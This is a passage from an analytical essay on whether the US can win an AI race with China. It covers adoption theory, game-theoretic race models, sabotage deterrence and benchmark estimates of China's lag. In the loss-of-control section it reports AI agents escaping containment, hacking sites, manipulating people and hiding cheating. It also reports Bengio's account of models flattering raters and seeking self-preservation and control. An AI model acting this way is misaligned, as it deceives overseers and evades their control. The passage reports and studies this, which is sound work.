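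Other combinations of cost and disruption favour different groups. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required less reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing was cheap but hard for established groups to accept, and al-Qaeda adopted it while the Provisional IRA did not. An innovation that is both cheap and easy to absorb should spread quickly and give nobody a lasting advantage.

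In his 2018 article, Horowitz left open how much AI would favor rich countries that moved first. If armed forces could build what they needed from commercial AI, he expected it to spread fast and narrow the gaps between countries. If the most valuable military uses needed secret research or huge amounts of computing power, he expected those early movers to gain more. He discussed narrow systems such as image recognition and deliberately excluded superintelligence.

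He has since favored adoption more firmly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, an interview about new weapons, he summed up his view as "amateurs talk about model parameters, and professionals talk about adoption". He thinks it unlikely that any single breakthrough will give one country a lead that others can't close, since the commercial rewards will keep many companies competing. If so, a country that falls behind in adoption would have time to catch up.

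His favourite example there is Prussia's defeat of France in 1870, which he credits to railways, rifles and telegraphs that the Prussians hadn't invented. This is a little oversimplified, because the Prussian infantry rifle was a Prussian design and Prussia's steel artillery was better than France's. But the French had the better rifle, with a much longer range, and still lost, partly because the Prussian army was far better organised to mobilise and move its troops.

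### Applying the argument to AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view of AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world through the same slow stages as electricity and the internet did. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

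They think the wait will be longest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but outside researchers who checked it on real patients found that it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that has read about this will test the next tool for a long time before trusting it.

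Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on the AI company DeepMind, makes a similar case but takes a more dramatic view of the technology. He says in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that the frontier is accelerating "really, really fast". Yet in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, recorded in June 2026, he rejects the idea that the first country with a self-improving model will have won. He calls the belief that such a model would sort out its own deployment the "singularity delusion". A company has to decide whether its customers must consent to an AI handling their data, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Its managers will fight over these decisions, and somebody also has to build the data centres and power stations.

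Mallaby also says that many companies let their staff use as much AI as they liked until they saw the bills, and now send simple questions to a cheap model and only the difficult ones to an expensive one. If most everyday work doesn't need the best model, a country without it is at less of a disadvantage than one would expect from benchmark scores.

Markets may not protect the first mover either. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out that AI products have few network effects. Unlike a telephone or a social network, a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person because others have it. The analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers to talk of winning "the AI future" rather than a race, because there is no clear end point. That future, for him, includes more electricity, a revived manufacturing base and workers who use the technology. He thinks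 China might do better than the United States once compute stops being the main constraint.

### Which country uses AI more

People who hold this view disagree about who is ahead. Ding thinks the United States is better placed, because it has more people with AI and software skills spread throughout its economy and because Chinese firms have been slow to adopt earlier digital tools. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI across factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

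Mallaby leans towards the second opinion after visiting four Chinese cities in March 2026. He describes AI cameras that inspect the Beijing to Shanghai bullet trains from below, and sensors that measure river pollution so reliably that downstream cities can pay upstream ones for cleaner water. None of this needs a frontier model. But he was there for eight days, says he isn't a China expert, and his hosts presumably showed him what they were proudest of.

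Surveys of AI use don't settle the matter because they measure different things. Microsoft estimates use in both countries from data on its own products, adjusted for how many people have other devices. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, reports on Chinese internet users. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American adults, and the software company SAS has surveyed managers in many countries about their organisations.

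| Source and date | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Working-age people who used generative AI | 28% | 16% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, August 2025 | Adults aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI | 55% | not covered |
| CNNIC, December 2025 | Users of generative AI as a share of the whole population | not covered | 43% |
| SAS, 2024 | Organisations using generative AI, according to their managers | 65% | 83% |
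| SAS, 2024 | Organisations that had fully implemented it | 24% | 19% |

Microsoft puts the United States well ahead in AI use, but its estimate for China is hard to reconcile with CNNIC's, probably because Microsoft has little data on phone use in China. If most of CNNIC's users are of working age, the two countries were roughly level in late 2025. Of these sources, only SAS asked organisations in both countries the same question. It found China ahead on trying AI and the United States ahead on fully implementing it, though the survey is now old and relies on managers describing their own success.

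Small changes in wording can change such figures a lot. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and a little under 10% said yes. When it asked instead about use in any business function, the share rose to about 17%. Both figures are far below SAS's 65%, mainly because the Census Bureau includes millions of very small firms.

People who think China is ahead often cite its factories. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. This is good evidence that Chinese manufacturers are willing to automate, but it isn't a measure of AI, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements. Better AI could still make use of the robots already in factories by controlling them.

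China's government has made widespread use of AI an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan's targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on the economics of AI, cites these targets as proof that China is running "the only race that pays".

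The plan doesn't say whether the 70% target refers to people, firms or devices, or how much use is enough to count, so officials will have a lot of freedom to declare success. The nearest available measure of progress is CNNIC's count of generative AI users, which rose from 249 million at the end of 2024 to 602 million a year later. At that pace, China could pass 70% of its population on time. But the count includes people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe, while Ding's theory is about firms that reorganise their work.

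In August 2025, more than half of working-age adults in the United States used generative AI, but Bick, Blandin and Deming found that people used it for only about 6% of all working hours.

### Whether AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies

An AI agent can help a company adopt it by reading the company's old software, writing code to connect to that software, and teaching the staff. None of the technologies in Ding's cases could do this; with electric motors, for example, people had to redesign the factories and train the mechanics. In Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers quickly and its "self-replication" could drive its own diffusion. Ding's reply focuses on other objections and leaves this one open, though it may be the most serious for his theory.

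AI has gained users much faster than electricity did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. They could start quickly because they already had phones and internet connections, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wait for a power line. It's less clear that deep use of AI has also spread faster. Computers were on many desks well before they did much for productivity, and the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

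The reply from the diffusion side is that agents can speed up only some of the work. Suppose a hospital group needs six years to make AI part of routine care, two to connect it to old record systems and four to win approval from regulators, settle who is liable for errors and change how its staff work. An agent that did all the software work overnight would cut six years to four, which is still much longer than a one-year lead in models. (These numbers are invented.)

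This reply is strong for hospitals, railways and power grids, and weaker for businesses that consist mostly of software and paperwork. It also assumes that existing organisations have to change. New firms can build around AI from the start, with no internal politics to overcome, and take customers from the old ones. A country where it is easy to start a company and let one fail might therefore get through the transition much sooner than Ding's history suggests, and both are easier in the United States than in most countries.

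Wide use also depends on some of the same resources as building frontier models. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US-China competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told the newsletter Faster, Please! in August 2026 that adoption is much harder to measure than model quality, but depends on firms' access to computing power, the energy available and the cost of running models at scale. Models are becoming cheaper to run, yet a country that wants AI in every office still needs enormous numbers of chips. Chip export controls that slow Chinese developers therefore slow Chinese users too. Ding criticises Washington for focusing on stopping breakthroughs from leaking to China, but that criticism applies better to rules about knowledge and people than to rules about chips.

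Fedasiuk also thinks part of the competition really is a race, which Ding's theory isn't well suited to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, which he believes alarmed China's security agencies. Every bank, water company and telephone company now wants the best model available, because a second-best one may miss a flaw that an attacker's model finds. In that contest, having the better model this month matters a great deal, even if few offices have adopted it.

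The strong reading of Michael's claim requires AI to move quickly in only a few such fields. An intelligence explosion would take place inside AI companies, which already have the chips, the skilled staff and a strong incentive to use their own models. A cyber attacker doesn't need the target's consent. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is good evidence that a short lead in models won't quickly bring economic dominance. It is much weaker evidence about whether one laboratory could gain a large lead over the rest, or whether a government could use a new capability before its rivals had a defence.

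## The view that the race itself endangers the winner

A laboratory that pulled far ahead and built superintelligence would still have to control it. Critics of the race think the laboratory might fail, and that haste makes failure more likely. In their view, the United States could beat China to superintelligence and still lose everything, along with China and everyone else. Hegseth told the American armed forces to treat slowness as a bigger danger than imperfect alignment. These critics think imperfect alignment is the bigger danger, at least for the most powerful systems.

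People who fear loss of control accept more of Michael's claim than Ding does. Ding doubts that building the best AI first is what brings power, while they mostly think such an AI could bring so much power that nobody should rush to build it.

### Bengio's warning

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible called the competition "a race where everyone loses". He said that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating on their tasks. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, but offer no convincing technical solution and blame the race for how fast they move. He replied that the race results from choices, many of them made by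 the companies themselves.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left in August 2026, reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. He expects worse incidents because he thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

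These incidents show that the leading developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will follow their instructions. The incidents alone don't establish a failure rate, which also depends on how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and hacking a website takes far less capability than overpowering a state. But a low failure rate would be less reassuring for a superintelligence than for today's agents, because a single failure might be enough for it to overpower a state.

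In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggests that the way developers train models may cause this behaviour. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then use trial and error to make the behaviour they reward more likely. Part of that reward depends on the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. Staying in operation and gaining control also help with almost any goal, so a model may pursue them without being asked. More capable models are better at finding such strategies, so if Bengio is right, the problem could grow as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

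He also rejects the argument that China must not win the race. In a letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that "neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely". If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little who builds it. But this answer depends on the competitors being about equally unprepared. If one had a 10% chance of causing a disaster and another a 40% chance, it would matter a great deal which finished first.

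### A model of cutting corners

The idea that competition makes developers careless is much older than these incidents. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned it into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down:

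score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. So a team that chooses s = 0.7 scores 0.3 points higher than an equally capable team that takes every precaution, but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When the maximum capability, µ, is large, most differences in score come from capability, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

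Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, even its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

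s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they dislike each other more, when there are more of them, and when skill matters less.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's level, s. That is worthwhile only if Δ is smaller than s × e, the benefit of winning. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

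The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for some simple cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, though the effect can reverse when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

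In the model, the race is surprisingly safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take risks. A government that spies on a rival's AI projects as a precaution could therefore become more reckless if it discovers a close race. But the model assumes there is always a race, so it leaves out the case in which a government learns that the rival it feared has no serious project, and relaxes.

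The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the right values of e and µ for the United States and China. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down, which is too pessimistic. Customers want agents that follow instructions, so some work on alignment makes a product more competitive.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant the two assumptions behind the case for racing, but argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

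The race could lead to war before anyone won it. If an American superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories while it still could, perhaps using cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. China might also try to steal the technology. Either outcome would be bad for the United States, because it would lose its lead if the spying succeeded, and China would have more reason to use force if it failed.

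Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger, and none helps the case for racing much. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its project, but that would be hard because the project would need enormous data centres. Or China might think its chances of winning are good enough not to risk an attack, but that means a close race, with no time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

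The United States could finish first and still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that racing for a decisive lead makes the danger worse, since an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the state that built it. The very fast progress needed for such a lead would also leave little time to develop controls, and methods that worked on a weaker system may fail on a much stronger one.

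Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would threaten the winner's political system. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy from China might therefore lose it at home.

The argument depends on borrowed assumptions, so it has little force against Sacks, who doesn't expect one model to leave the rest behind and whose goal is market share. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The danger to democracy may also restrain leaders less than the other two dangers, because a president who expected to hold that power might not count it as a loss.

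People who think a race is inevitable often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended game clear.)

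The example also shows how much trust is needed. Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability p. It can expect 10p from holding back, and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections would not have to be perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. And if a government valued winning alone more than mutual restraint, it would be back in the prisoner's dilemma and would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

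Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Yet Katzke and Futerman concede that self-interest can also favour building. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it will build its own, though this endangers all of humanity. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

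### How much risk makes racing a mistake

A simpler calculation shows how the choice depends on the risk of disaster. It is an illustration, and the values are invented. For the leading country, winning is worth 1, a slowdown that both countries keep to is worth 0.6, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. If there is no disaster, the leader wins with probability 0.8. Let d be the probability that racing ends in disaster. Then

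value of racing = 0.8 × (1 − d)

With no risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.8, more than the slowdown's 0.6. The two are equal when the risk, d, is 25%, so the leader should prefer the slowdown if the risk is any higher. This threshold changes a lot if one of the other numbers changes.

| Change to the example | Racing is better only if d is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The leader wins with probability 0.9 | 33% |
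| The leader wins with probability 0.7 | 14% |
| The slowdown is worth 0.7 | 13% |
| The slowdown is worth 0.4 | 50% |
| Losing is worth 0.3 | 30% |
| Disaster is worth −1 | 11% |
| The slowdown has a 30% chance of failing, and the rival then wins | 48% |

A leader with a big advantage has more reason to race. If its chance of winning were 0.6 or less, it should prefer the slowdown even if the race itself posed no danger to the winner. Racing is also more attractive here if defeat would be milder, because a country that races risks losing, while a slowdown that holds removes that risk.

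How bad a disaster would be matters at least as much. In the original example, human extinction is no worse than losing to China, an assumption that favors racing. If disaster is instead worth −9, racing makes sense only when d is below about 2%. But someone who thinks China would probably cheat can accept a much higher risk of disaster and still prefer to race.

Expert opinion doesn't settle whether the risk is above or below the threshold. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. A 10% risk favours racing in the original example, is close to the threshold if disaster is worth −1, and is far above it if disaster is worth −9. The survey asked about AI in general, and the risk in a hurried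 race could be higher.

The calculation so far compares racing with a slowdown by both countries. A country that slowed down alone might lose, which is worth 0 in the original example, and racing is worth more than 0 unless disaster is certain. So the calculation can support a verified agreement to slow down without supporting a slowdown by one country alone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other, even without trust, if each could wreck the other's project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that seeks dominance through superintelligence should expect its rivals to stop it, perhaps first by secretly corrupting its training runs and, as a last resort, by destroying its data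 centres. They conclude that no state will try, because every state can foresee this response.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), and think the world is already close to it. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make those centres transparent enough for rivals to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial use. If they are right, nobody can win the race in the strong sense, because rivals would step in first.

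Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons is the weak point. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a country under attack can be fairly sure that its retaliation will cause terrible damage. AI improves in small steps, so China would have to decide which training run went too far. A country could also hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. Sabotage might only delay the work, since engineers can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere.

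Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threat of sabotage is believable. The United States, they note, said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that feared nuclear war more than American dominance might not attack the data centres. The United States could encourage that fear by hardening its data centres and promising massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than living under the threat of sabotage without agreed rules.

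In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on how much spies can see of a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but a better algorithm isn't. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model built at unusually low cost. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Fear could make this worse, since a state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

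Defenders of MAIM have answered some of these objections. One, in a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests drawing a red line at putting thousands of AIs to work on fully automated AI research. That would probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive by arguing that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and the threat is self-defence. It also predicts that norms will adapt, as they did to nuclear deterrence.

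In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, says the idea depends on there being a level of progress that outsiders can detect in time and at which intervening would prevent smarter-than-human AI. The proposed red line meets this condition only if automated research needs a large, visible data centre and takes months instead of weeks. If either is false, MAIM could fail as a deterrent, and governments might still attack each other's data centres without having prevented the race.

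### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in his 2026 book chapter "The most dangerous fiction" that talk of a race helps to create one. His argument fits the trust dilemma well. If each government prefers restraint but will race when it expects the other to, an American speech about beating China makes Chinese leaders less confident that America will hold back. China then speeds up, and American officials can cite that as proof that China is racing.

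The "missile gap" is a useful precedent because a mistaken belief that a rival was ahead helped to produce an arms race. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but it had only a handful in service by 1961. The United States went on to deploy about a thousand of its own, and in the following years the Soviet Union built enough to match them.

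If officials stopped talking about a race, they would remove one reason for mistrust, but other causes would remain. Companies would still compete for customers, and Beijing probably learns more about American intentions from American limits on chip sales than from speeches.

### The case for leading anyway

Some people reject the premise. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that superintelligence "remains theoretical" and draws attention and money away from people AI already harms. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race ends with AI taking over, "speculative science fiction". Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would obey, because none exists.

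The reply that superintelligence is a fantasy doesn't help the strong reading of Michael's claim, because superintelligence is the quickest way for a short lead to become permanent. A defender of racing needs to argue more narrowly that superintelligence is coming but its makers will probably be able to control it. Bengio is confident that people can build AI that stays under human control, but he doubts they will manage it at the present pace.

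Another reply is that a careful leader who slows down may let a less careful rival win. This is hard to dismiss, because unilateral restraint does so badly in the payoff example, but it is also very easy for a leader to believe that it is the careful one. Bengio points out in his letter that each American company claims that only it would use the technology morally, and they can't all be right. The argument needs evidence that the rival is more reckless and that slowing down would let it win rather than just narrow the gap.

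A lead can also give a country time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. The argument has support in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader whose position everyone knows becomes more careful as its lead grows. A country a year ahead could spend six months testing its most powerful system and still finish first. So measures that widen the American lead, such as export controls, might make a disaster less likely, provided the leader uses some of its lead for safety. Katzke and Futerman answer that a large, visible lead might provoke China to attack.

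How long an AI company can pause for safety work without being overtaken depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, which for an American company is usually another American company. If OpenAI paused for six months to test a model, Anthropic or Google could overtake it long before any Chinese company did. To turn a national lead into time for safety work, the US government would probably have to slow all the country's leading AI companies at once, using the kind of regulation that people often oppose by citing the race with China.

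## How far the United States leads China and whether the lead lasts

The United States has the best AI models, and most careful estimates in 2026 put China between four and eight months behind. Much of Michael's claim depends on the length of this lead, L. In the summer, some published figures made the gap look almost closed, and by December a revised test made it look wide again. Part of that change was real, but much of it came from how people measured the gap.

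### The published measures

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field that Caixin Global (2026) summarised in April, measures the percentage difference between the benchmark scores of the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, does the same. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported its figures, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) later reported a further fall in the gap.

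Other researchers estimate the lag in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared the two countries' models since 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's scores to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made its own estimate for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

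| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Best US and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | Best US and Chinese models | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Best US and Chinese models | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After a September 2026 release | Best US and Chinese models | 3% |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best US and Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
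| CAISI | April 2026 | US frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4.4 months |

The open-weight figures are only a rough guide to China's position, since some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some American ones publish theirs. But in 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, though the report's estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

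Percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on how hard the test is. On an easy test, two models might score 95% and 98% even though one can do much harder work. In late October, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, made its index more difficult by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that the same model now ranks twelfth with 47 points, 28% below the 65 points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the revision was reasonable because long, difficult work is what matters now.

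Bloomberg's fall from 9% to 3% probably does reflect Chinese progress, but also tests on which all the best models were doing well.

### How to turn scores into months

To compute a lag, researchers take the best Chinese model's score, find when an American model first reached it, and count the months between the two releases. The result depends on having a scale that stays meaningful as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which in its basic form predicts that

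benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Here k is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so an easy benchmark has little influence on the ranking of the strongest models.

On Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the first American model to outscore it. K2.6 was released on 20 April and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release on 18 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, was just below K2.6 at 150.0.

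Converting the gap in scores into time gives nearly the same answer. When K2.6 came out, the best public American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, which was 6.1 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a 6.1-point gain takes a little over five months. The two methods don't always agree this closely. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap between open and closed models at four months and also at 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

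The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the top of that range, K2.6 would have matched GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. So a difference of a month or two between published estimates of China's lag means very little.

The lag also looks smallest on the day of a big Chinese release, because it then grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, came out in July and scored about 155.5 by scaling01's unofficial calculation. That score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. By 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 according to Epoch AI's November newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, a model no better than K3 would have been nine months behind. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, so the true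 lag was probably shorter.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced K3 on 16 July 2026 as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

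China had caught up in some kinds of programming. K3 ranked first among models that write the visible parts of websites, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). It came third on the older, easier version of Artificial Analysis's index. Using that index, scaling01 estimates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index.

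Tests heavy in coding tend to make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. A computer can check whether a program works, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts, and they know which coding benchmarks customers look at. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Even on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, and none of the 35 tested cyber attack, biology or chemistry.

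*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports hacking tests run by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In one test, models tried to break into a simulated company network with no active defenders, an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes also gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The strongest American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, while K3 managed none.

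The Decoder reports that the British institute had earlier estimated the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four. K3's general scores fit these estimates much better than they fit the idea that it had erased the lead. K3 was still a real advance, far better than the Chinese models of a few months earlier.

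### Private tests and unreleased models

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails US models by eight months is at the high end. One possible reason, according to a commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, is that DeepSeek did worst on tests that CAISI keeps private. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to public benchmarks, which would make the private tests more accurate. But outsiders can't check a US government test that favours US models, and a Chinese institute might choose tests with the opposite result. The best remedy would be private tests from an organisation that neither government runs.

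Release dates also hide part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, for a limited group, and the public got the related Fable 5 only in June. China's lag is three and a half months longer if measured from February rather than June. Chinese companies also test models before releasing them, so the lag should be corrected only by the difference between the two countries' delays. Scaling01 thinks American safety testing adds perhaps a month.

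The size of the lead also depends on whether one measures back to when the United States had what China has now, or forward to when China will have what the United States has now. The forward measure is usually more important to a military planner, but it requires a forecast. Scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI and that Chinese models will reach that score between late December 2026 and June 2027, most likely in March. The forward gap would then be about eleven months, twice the backward gap for K3.

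### Compute

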